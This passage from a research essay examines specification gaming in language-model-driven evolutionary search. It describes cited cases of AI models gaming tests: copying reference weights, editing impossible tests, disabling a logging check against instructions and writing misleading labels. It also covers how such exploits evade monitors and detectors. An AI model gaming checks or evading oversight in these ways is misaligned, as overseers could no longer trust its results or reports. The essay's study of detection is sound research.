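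Selection builds on whatever scored, so the search as a whole is opportunistic even though the operator isn't. People tend to describe the two in the same words, and wording that implies intent therefore isn't evidence that the operator aims at the loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's candidates return unexpected types "in order to trick the evaluation function", and the developers of The AI Scientist call its attempts to run for longer "sneaky". Dharna and colleagues, who quote those developers, use similar language for digital organisms produced by random mutation, writing that those that stopped replicating under test had evolved to "recognize" the test inputs and "play dead".

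### Tests that separate the grades

A researcher can learn more by varying one thing and seeing how the operator's proposals change. The table gives rough predictions for how often the model proposes an exploit.

| Grade | The prompt includes the evaluator's code | The prompt forbids gaming | A fix closes the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No change | No change | The model keeps proposing the exploit |
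| Opportunistic | Little change | Little change | Proposals fade as they stop scoring |
| Knowing | May rise | Falls, if the model complies | Proposals fade as they stop scoring |
| Targeted | Rises | Falls, if the model complies | The model looks for another flaw |

Hacker agents found the KernelBench timing trick twice when they were shown the code and never in 49 attempts without it, consistent with the prediction in the table. But those agents had been instructed to cheat, so it was already clear that they were aiming for a loophole.

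Greater freedom to edit can also increase gaming. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using language models to evolve computer systems software, reports that gaming became much more frequent when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of submitting a limited set of edits. On the Cloudcast data-transfer task, the model was supposed to improve one path-finding function. With full rewrites, it could leave out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. The model presumably had much the same information about the evaluator in both set-ups. The extra freedom leaves more room for both deliberate and careless exploits.

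Experimenters can also hide or reveal past scores. In the circle-packing runs by Ishibashi and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex produced exploits about twice as often when it could look up earlier attempts in a database. That would fit opportunism if the database still contained high-scoring exploits for the agents to imitate. With two runs per condition, the difference could also be noise.

A prohibition is most informative when it doesn't name the exploit. If a model stops copying the reference answer when told only "don't cheat", it must already have had the information that copying was cheating. A more specific prompt, such as "don't copy the reference answer", may have supplied that information itself. If the copying continues, the model may have failed to recognise the exploit, or may have recognised it and not complied.

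A test that closes the loophole has to count proposed exploits rather than surviving ones, since selection would remove a useless exploit whatever its origin. It also has to run long enough for the proposals to change. A habit from training may persist through a whole run, because the model's weights don't change. AlphaEvolve's users do something close to this test whenever they fix an evaluator and restart. Bäuerle and colleagues could use their logs to compare proposals before and after each fix, but they don't report doing so.

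The remaining kind of evidence is what the model writes about its own change. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could use clues to answer questions that were otherwise infeasible. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used the clue. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention an elaborate exploit, that is some evidence that the model wasn't aiming at it. When the change is as small as a missing slice, the omission is hardly any evidence, because the model could make that change without written reasoning.

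Dharna and colleagues call it an open question whether such reasoning can be trusted, since a neural network can compute things that never appear in its output. They also cite an argument that reasoning becomes less reliable evidence as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training. The full reasoning is often unavailable, because companies publish only summaries of it or hide it completely.

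A model's actions can show whether it aimed at a loophole more clearly than its explanations do. In *Evo-Bench*, a model improves the software around another model and can inspect expected answers and scores while it works. If it searches online for the benchmark's answer key, the tool log records the search, which is unlikely to be accidental.

### The altered answer and the missing slice

Novikov says FunSearch "figured out" where the reference answer was stored and changed it, which sounds like a targeted exploit. But he doesn't quote the model's reasoning, show the code or say how often this happened.

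The model could also have found the loophole by accident. Novikov also mentions programs that changed their input arguments or global variables, which programmers often do by mistake. If the reference answer was accessible in the same way, a program could have accidentally changed it and scored higher, and later programs could have built on that change. FunSearch drew about a million samples per problem, so an accident with odds of one in a million per sample would occur at least once in about 63% of searches. Novikov also described the models as "very simple", which makes a deliberate search for the answer less likely. But if a program literally looked up a memory address and wrote to it, that would be an odd mistake.

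The exploit's ancestors would help show whether the operator aimed at the loophole, but no record of them is public. A series of programs that each interfered a little more with the answer would suggest opportunism, while a complete exploit that appeared in one step, with code to find the address, would suggest targeting.

Poudel and colleagues describe the prompt behind the policy that kept the whole cache because its code had lost a slice. They list general instructions, the parent program and a few other programs from the archive, but not the evaluator's code. Until a version without the slice had scored well, the model could therefore only have guessed that nothing checked the length of the output.

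The researchers turned off the model's reasoning for the 1,500-iteration run, so there is no written plan to inspect. Early in the same run, the model cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5, also in code that was supposed to be off limits, and Poudel and colleagues mention no gain in score from it. A model that damages code like that could easily lose a slice by accident. The paper isn't consistent about whether the prompt told the model to stay inside the editable region. If it did, the edit broke an instruction, but the model could have broken it without noticing the missing check.

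The model most likely removes the slice by accident, and a cheap experiment could test this. A researcher could give the model the same parent program a thousand times and count how often it removes the slice, then repeat this with a similar program in which losing the slice would lower the score. Similar counts would suggest that the model tends to edit carelessly.

The best evidence that a language model aimed at a loophole in a program search is the Cloudcast program that searched through running functions for names such as "sim" and "eval". Planning data transfers doesn't require finding the evaluator. But the model might not have knowingly written an exploit. The program tried to use those functions to compare its own options, which the model could have treated as a clever way to optimise.

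### Agents that cheat against instructions

Most experiments on whether a model aims at the loophole involve coding agents, not mutation operators in an evolutionary loop. An agent usually works on one task over many turns, sees its own failed attempts and has to submit something at the end. A typical mutation operator writes one change to a program it didn't write and never learns directly what happened to that change. The agent studies are good evidence of what language models can recognise and are willing to do, but the rates they report don't transfer to evolutionary search. Ishibashi's operators are the closest match, since they were coding agents inside an evolutionary loop. But the agent that checked their programs judged the code, so its counts combine all four grades.

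METR used automated monitors to read models' reasoning during its 2025 evaluations and catalogue the cheating. It concluded that the models know users don't want them to cheat in this way and do it anyway, which makes the exploits at least knowing in the terms used here.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, used a task on which METR had reported a cheating rate of almost 100%. OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a script that trains a model, while keeping the resulting weights almost the same as a reference copy. It could cheat by skipping the training and copying the reference weights. A language-model judge found that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. o3's visible text included the remark "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

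The author then varied the prompt:

- A sentence saying that o3 couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own made no difference.
- A complete rewrite of the instructions for clarity made no difference either.
- A warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to 3 of 10 runs.
- A version that presented the task as an ordinary request from a colleague brought the cheating back.

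If the warning had no effect, a split as lopsided as 10 and 3 would arise only about once in 650 times. The warning mostly worked without naming the exploit, even though the sentence that did name it failed. This combination is more revealing than the drop itself, because the opposite would be more likely if o3 had simply misunderstood the task. The model seems to have had the information all along that copying was cheating, and to have acted on it only when cheating had consequences. This is about as direct as evidence of a knowing exploit gets, though it comes from one task and one model, and the author tested the judge on only a few examples.

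Such cases have continued. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR began for a risk report covering early 2026, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It includes only such incidents, so it can't be used to calculate how often agents do this.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted exploits without judging each one. They took 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. A program that follows the description fails in both versions, so any program that passes has violated the specification.

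The main prompts instructed the models not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. The same model can therefore appear to cheat often or rarely, depending on the task.

Passing one of these tests doesn't show whether the operator aimed at the loophole. If GenProg passed one, it would also count as cheating, even though it would be an accident. The evidence of aim comes from what happened in the conflicting version when the researchers changed the conditions.

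| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one, repository tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one, repository tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
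| Option to stop and ask for a human, repository tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, repository tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which is impossible. A model that chose the tests under that prompt wasn't clearly disobeying. The results in the last two rows are harder to explain this way. The models were supposed to stop only if they found an error in the task, so GPT-5 could apparently recognise the contradiction in many of the tasks where it had otherwise cheated, though it may sometimes have just given up. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

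Hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating to almost nothing, although it hurt honest performance on the original tasks. An operator with no information about the tests would pass equally often whether or not the tests were visible, so most of these exploits can't have been accidental. When the models could read the tests but not change them, some kinds of cheating continued, such as code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

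One of GPT-5's exploits closely resembles the AlphaEvolve list that reported a false length. A test required one value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a new class that counted as equal to any string, with the comment "Compare equal to any string to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality." The comment shows that GPT-5 aimed the change at the tests, but not that it represented the change as illegitimate, since "flexible equality" makes the requirement sound reasonable.

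Claude Opus 4.1 gave a similar excuse. The task was to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings, and the altered test expected the old name to take priority. The model wrote code that gave the old name priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up the justification or misunderstood the task. Even with full access to the reasoning, it can be hard to tell whether a model exploited a test knowingly or out of confusion.

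### Whether understanding brings intent

Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models supply a search with "a sophisticated understanding of norms and expectations that the model learns to exploit". Applied to mutation operators, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model has learned what users usually want and where evaluators tend to be weak.
2. It can therefore tell a change that does the job from a change that only scores well.
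3. The prompt asks for a higher score.
4. So when the two come apart, the model will knowingly choose the score.

The agent experiments support the second step, at least for some models and tasks. The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A model that can tell the two kinds of change apart can knowingly exploit the loophole, but it can also deliberately refuse to, and something else has to determine which it does.

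Reinforcement learning is one possible source of language models' tendency to game specifications. Many recent models were trained on large numbers of mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks. If some of those checks had loopholes, training would have rewarded the models for exploiting them. In that case, a model with just as much understanding but different training might not have the tendency.

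The best evidence for this objection comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026), which introduces eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and a script checks only that the answer is in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the file was empty, read the script and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another, a customer-service bot can withhold its feedback link from angry customers.

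One study compared four pairs of models in which the second model was the first with further reinforcement learning on reasoning. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. Since both models in a pair share most of their knowledge, knowledge alone can't explain the increase. It was also largest in the settings most similar to the training, averaging 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The much higher exploit rate for R1-Zero than for DeepSeek-V3, mentioned earlier, also suggests that this kind of training increases gaming.

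Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the models without the extra training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The models with the extra training more often mentioned facts relevant to gaming, such as that an answer could score without the task description, but the other models may have considered the same facts without writing them down. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had rewarded exploits or whether long reasoning aimed at a correct answer encourages gaming in general. The increase outside coding suggests that the models learned something broader than a few tricks for passing tests.

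All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. But the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. At least some exploits seem to work more like habits than plans. Such a habit is opportunistic, and training scores shaped it before the evolutionary search began.

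Reinforcement learning on reasoning can't fully explain exploits in evolutionary search, because FunSearch's exploits came from models that predate such training. It could still explain why newer models knowingly propose exploits. A good test would be to run two otherwise similar models, one with this training and one without, in the same evolutionary loop with the same flawed evaluator, and compare their proposals.

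The other objection is that understanding also lets a model see what the user meant and do that instead. Dharna and colleagues mention this as a past hope and reject it because pretrained models still game their rewards. Their collection includes a partial counterexample. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, starting from models that had learned by imitating videos of human players. One agent found that it could get the reward for a crafted item by making the item appear in its inventory without crafting it. An agent that started from a model trained only on the opening minutes of human games, where players constantly make basic tools, didn't do this. The researchers thought it was less likely to exploit the glitch because it was better at crafting items properly. That skill is knowledge of how to do the task, not of what the designers wanted, but it still reduced gaming.

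Unlike GenProg, which no prompt could have affected, language models can follow a stated intention. GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% shows how much difference this can make. The prompt for EvoMO-SR, a formula-finding system, asked for formulas that captured the underlying physics, and the system never ended with the shortcut that its rival kept finding.

Compliance with instructions against gaming is uneven. In the 2026 study, prompts that forbade the specific exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Gaming fell almost to zero in a sales-recording setting but much less in the coding settings. Those prompts named the exploit, which the user of an evolutionary search usually can't do because nobody has found it yet. More capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet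 3.7. Ability and compliance seem at least partly separate, and developers can influence both.

A low rate of gaming may not be enough to keep exploits out of an evolutionary search. A coding agent that cheats on 1% of its tasks is fairly trustworthy. But if a mutation operator gamed at the same rate, a search with 200 proposals would have an 87% chance of producing at least one exploit, and selection could then fill the population with its descendants. The search would look as if it were aimed at the loophole, even though 99% of the operator's proposals were honest.

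## Whether exploits are better hidden

An exploit can stay hidden whether or not the mutation operator aimed at the loophole. In an evolutionary search this matters more than in a single program, because selection keeps copying the exploit until someone notices it. There are at least four ways for an exploit to escape notice:

- unexamined: people see the candidate's score but never look at the candidate
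- opaque: someone looks but can't work out what the candidate does
- disguised: the candidate looks like honest work
- evasive: the candidate interferes with what the check measures

A single exploit can fit several of these descriptions. An exploit may go unnoticed for a long time simply because nobody looked for it, so late discovery isn't by itself evidence that a mutation operator hides exploits well.

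### Exploits that nobody examined

Many of the known exploits from blind mutation were obvious once someone looked, though sometimes that person had to be an expert. When GenProg's candidates suddenly got perfect scores, the researchers opened the programs and saw that they were still broken. Lehman and colleagues include an anecdote from Marc Schoenauer, whose team evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The maps scored very well on a standard geological measure, and the team was delighted until an expert pointed out that they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept.

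Some exploits from language models are just as obvious. No arithmetic trick is needed to distrust a circle packing that scores above 10^10, but a little arithmetic gives a precise limit. The 26 circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most that of the unit square, and it follows that

Σ r ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 in the runs that had no other check. This removes the most extreme exploits, but one that scored 2.7 would have passed and looked like a new record.

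The exploit in the cache-compression search was harder to notice because its score had a natural ceiling. A policy that kept every token scored 95.6, about what an excellent compression method would score. The researchers also had reason to think they were checking for this. Poudel and colleagues state in their appendix that the evaluator rejects any policy that returns the wrong number of tokens, and that this rule applied to the 1,500-iteration run. Yet the top-ranked policy in that run returned every token. They later drafted tighter limits on which code a mutation may change, so perhaps the mutation had altered the code meant to enforce the rule.

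### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

The clearest case of an evasive exploit came from blind mutation. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. His organisms could also gain by performing certain tasks, which made their code run faster and so let them replicate faster. To separate the two effects, he tried to remove every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system did the following:

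1. It paused the main experiment.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. It deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

Replication rates should therefore never have risen, but after staying flat for a while they started to climb. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

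The exploit could evolve without any organism having information about the purpose of the test. A mutation that sped up replication everywhere led to deletion, while one that sped it up everywhere except on the test inputs left more descendants. The exploit could probably also evolve in two steps. A mutation that only stopped replication on the test inputs would pass the filter, and would reduce replication only slightly if those exact inputs were rare elsewhere. Any later mutation for speed would then pass as well.

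Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that does so half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow during the test. Even a much lower chance is enough if plenty of mutants take the test. If each of 20 fast mutants has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

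1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The survivor can then leave copies, and a copy without new mutations doesn't have to take the test again.

The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors, so a single lucky result was no longer enough to escape removal.

So selection against getting caught can produce concealment in organisms that have no understanding of what they are doing. Dharna and colleagues use the same experiment to question how far researchers can rely on reading a language model's reasoning, since these organisms got around a control without producing any reasoning to read.

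### Puzzles with false labels

Language models make a different kind of concealment easy, because they can write explanations that another reader believes. The best-documented case in an evolutionary search is ACES, the project whose puzzles were labelled as needing skills they didn't need. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) used 20 skills, which gave 21,700 possible combinations. For each new puzzle, the system picked a target combination and showed three existing puzzles from the nearest combinations to the model that wrote new ones.

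In early experiments, the first model also described its own puzzles. When it listed the target skills in its description of a simple, generic puzzle, the labelling model based its labels on that description, and the puzzle went into the archive under a rare combination of skills.

This made the false descriptions spread. When the system takes an example from a combination that contains only one puzzle, it always takes that puzzle. In a combination with 100 equally difficult puzzles, each has a 1% chance of being chosen. A false label could therefore make a dull puzzle up to 100 times as likely to serve as an example, and the system then copied its misleading description into later puzzles.

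Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying, but it may not have been trying to deceive the labeller. Its prompt asked for a puzzle with particular skills, and a model could easily list those skills in the description but fail to write a puzzle that needed them. Selection would have spread such puzzles whether or not the deception was intended. The puzzles were also simple, so a programmer who read the code would probably have noticed the mismatch.

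The fix was to keep the first model's claims away from the labeller. In the published version, a separate step describes each finished puzzle without reference to the target skills, and the labeller reads the puzzle, a solution and this description. (Dharna and colleagues say the labeller saw only the solution.) Pourcel and colleagues say this reduces the problem, but warn that a search can game any feedback from an AI model.

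They measured difficulty more objectively by having a model attempt each puzzle 50 times and discarding the puzzles it never solved. They pointed out that this method had a loophole too, though they never saw it exploited. A puzzle that ignored the answer and reported success at random one time in 50 would look extremely hard, and it would have a 64% chance of being "solved" at least once in 50 attempts.

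### An agent that disabled a check

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench from 20% to 50% in 80 iterations. In a smaller experiment, they tried to use it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agent. When given very long input, Claude sometimes wrote out results of tests it had never run.

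Each new agent attempted three tasks and could score up to two points on each, one for a log with no invented tool use and one for using real tools throughout. One agent averaged 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for instance by deleting invented results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. Its last modification removed a signal that the check depended on, although the instructions prohibited this.

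The exploit was evasive and somewhat disguised, since comments in the changed code describe the edit as an improvement to record-keeping. Improving record-keeping may even have been the model's reason for the edit, and a well-meant edit that ignored an instruction would look much the same.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent. Gaming was more frequent when they left it visible, so hiding it helped but did not prevent this exploit. Their check relied on the agent's own log, so it had the same weakness as Ofria's test, which relied on the organism's behavior while it was being tested. In both cases, the candidate itself produced the evidence.

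This is one known case in a run of 150 iterations, too little evidence to show how often language-model mutation produces evasive exploits. The exploit seems to have been easier to explain than the organisms were, because the system stores every version of the agent and the changes between them. Anyone could trace the perfect score to one short edit with meaningful variable names.

### Whether readable code makes exploits easier to find

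There is a good argument that language models should make exploits easier to detect. They write code with names, comments and a familiar structure, whereas blind mutation can produce designs that experts struggle to explain. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit relied on logic cells that had no visible connection to its output, and the evolved radio made no sense until its designers analysed it.

FunSearch gives some support to this argument. Its researchers noticed that one high-scoring function used each number's position in a list only by taking the position's remainder after division by four. This suggested a symmetry in the solutions, and when they restricted the search to symmetric solutions, it quickly found much better ones. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, told the team that he learned something from the programs that he would not have learned from a bare list of numbers.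 If people can learn mathematics from a program, they can presumably also see when it exploits a flaw in how it is scored.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents evolve programs and run their own experiments. An audit of the system covered the programs, scripts and reasoning from 90 runs. Error messages had revealed the evaluator's location on disk 120 times, but no program or script used it, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the evaluator's file. With no cases in 90 runs, the true share of runs that would use the location is probably below about 3%.

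The audit did find that programs in two other runs had made extra calculations and put the results in error messages, which the system passed back to the model. In one run, the model had first tested whether such a message would reach it. Neither program leaked any hidden test data. The auditors could identify this behaviour because the code and reasoning were readable, but an audit can still miss a trick that nobody thought to look for.

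But readability also depends on what is being mutated. GenProg's exploits came from blind mutation, and they were also easy to read because they were mostly equivalent to a single deletion from a program that people had written. The circuits were hard to understand largely because circuits are harder to read than source code.

Language-model searches can also produce programs that are hard for people to check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An early program was a known type of probe with one simple addition, while one from the end of the run had complicated gating and regularisation. The team encountered unintentional reward hacking during this work. The later program would have taken much more effort to check, though it wasn't necessarily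 an exploit.

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had more code than they could read. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, they relied on score charts, pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced, and AI-written summaries that gave only a vague idea of each program's strategy. A picture can expose an exploit, such as overlapping circles, that would be hard to find in the code. A summary is less reliable if the model that writes it relies on the program's comments, as the labeller in ACES did.

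Comments and names in code help a reader only when they are accurate. GPT-5's comment about "flexible equality", for example, made an exploit sound like a design choice.

| Way of escaping notice | Blind mutation | Language-model mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexamined | Deleted answer files | Cache policy that kept every token |
| Opaque | Evolved radio | Late AlphaEvolve probes, not known to be exploits |
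| Disguised | No clear case | False skill labels in ACES |
| Evasive | Organisms that stopped replicating | Agent that disabled a check |

Disguise is the one row where language models seem to add something new. The most opaque exploit in the table came from blind mutation.

### How well detectors work

A fair comparison would run the same detector on exploits from both kinds of mutation, and nobody seems to have done this. The available detection rates cover only exploits by language models, and most come from coding agents that were not part of an evolutionary search.

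In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of catching such exploits. They gave 154 hard programming problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back up to ten tests per problem, watched for changes to the test files, and had language models judge the finished programs. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

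| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Flagged 14 programs: 7 exploits, 3 shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, 4 honest mistakes |
| Changes to test files | Flagged 6 runs, but all 6 programs passed the tests legitimately |
| GPT-5 as judge | Missed 2 of 12 exploits and wrongly flagged 3 of 296 other programs |

The last row covers only the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. All of the judge's misses, and two of its three false alarms, were on nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, where what counts as cheating is debatable.

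The held-out tests also failed to catch three of Claude's programs, which passed every test using shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they left out the same cases.

These results can't rule out well-hidden exploits, even though they make the judge look excellent. People reviewed 27 suspicious cases and spot-checked the rest. An exploit that fooled all the automated checks would most likely be counted as honest work, so the judge's recorded misses are mainly those that another method caught. Gabor and colleagues also expect judges to do worse on larger codebases, as ImpossibleBench found on SWE-bench.

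In an evolutionary search, even a good monitor would raise many false alarms. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, whose monitor missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates and 1% are exploits. A monitor with those error rates would catch 83 exploits, miss 17, and flag about 455 honest programs. Only 15% of the programs it flagged would be exploits, and selection could copy any of the 17 it missed.

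Detection rates are much lower when the exploits are deliberately subtle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test built from 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the exploits gradual and hard to spot, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

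These percentages aren't shares of exploits caught. They are "macro F1" scores, which average how well the detector does on exploits and on honest sessions. For each group,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the detector's verdicts for that group that are right, and recall is the share of the group that it finds. On an evenly mixed set, guessing by coin flip would score about 50%. So if the sessions in the one-at-a-time test were about evenly mixed, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because it gave the same verdict too often.

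Models were worse at detecting exploits that depend on the code's purpose than exploits visible in its form. People did well on both. If language models tend to produce exploits that look sensible line by line, as in ACES, automated detectors may be worst at catching the best-disguised exploits. But these sessions were written to be difficult, so the scores probably understate how well detectors do on ordinary exploits.

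Comparing programs could help detect exploits in evolutionary search, which produces hundreds of programs for the same task. Deshpande and colleagues found that detection improved when more of the sessions in a group contained no exploits. A detector would therefore work best early in a run, before the descendants of an exploiting program fill the population.

Errors in detection also affect published gaming rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reports that agents gamed 21% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. Two language models judged the runs, with access to recomputed scores and to logs of what each agent had read and written. If both judges missed an exploit, the true rate would be higher than the reported one.

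### Screening during a search

A team can look for loopholes before the search or for exploits while it runs. AlphaEvolve's critique agent works before the search, so it never sees the programs the search produces. One mathematician who used the agent said that searches that seemed to be doing well were still often cheating. Bäuerle and colleagues give no detection rate for the agent.

Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, uses the second agent to inspect the candidates themselves and keep detected exploits from becoming parents. With these inspections, the larger model's top recorded scores were a believable 2.63 to 2.64. Inspections use part of the budget, so the larger model's screened searches produced about a quarter fewer programs.

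Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the second agent was wrong, but it flagged none of the roughly 376 programs that the smaller model wrote, so its false-alarm rate on those programs was probably below 1%. If the rate was as low on the larger model's programs, most of the 7.8% to 16.6% that it flagged were real exploits. The results don't show how many exploits it missed.

Screening can also change which exploits survive, as it did with Ofria's organisms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of ordinary exploits but only 10% of a rarer kind, which makes up 1% of exploits at first. If both kinds score equally well and their descendants face the detector again in every generation, the rarer kind would make up 8% of surviving exploits after one generation, 45% after two and 88% after three. There would be far fewer exploits overall, but most of those left would be the kind the detector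 usually misses.

This would happen with either kind of mutation, but a language model might produce the rarer kind of exploit more often to begin with, particularly if it depends on a convincing explanation. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in a language-model search. Vesper's records might be enough for a first test. A researcher could have people reread a sample of the programs that passed inspection and see whether missed exploits were more common late in a run than early.
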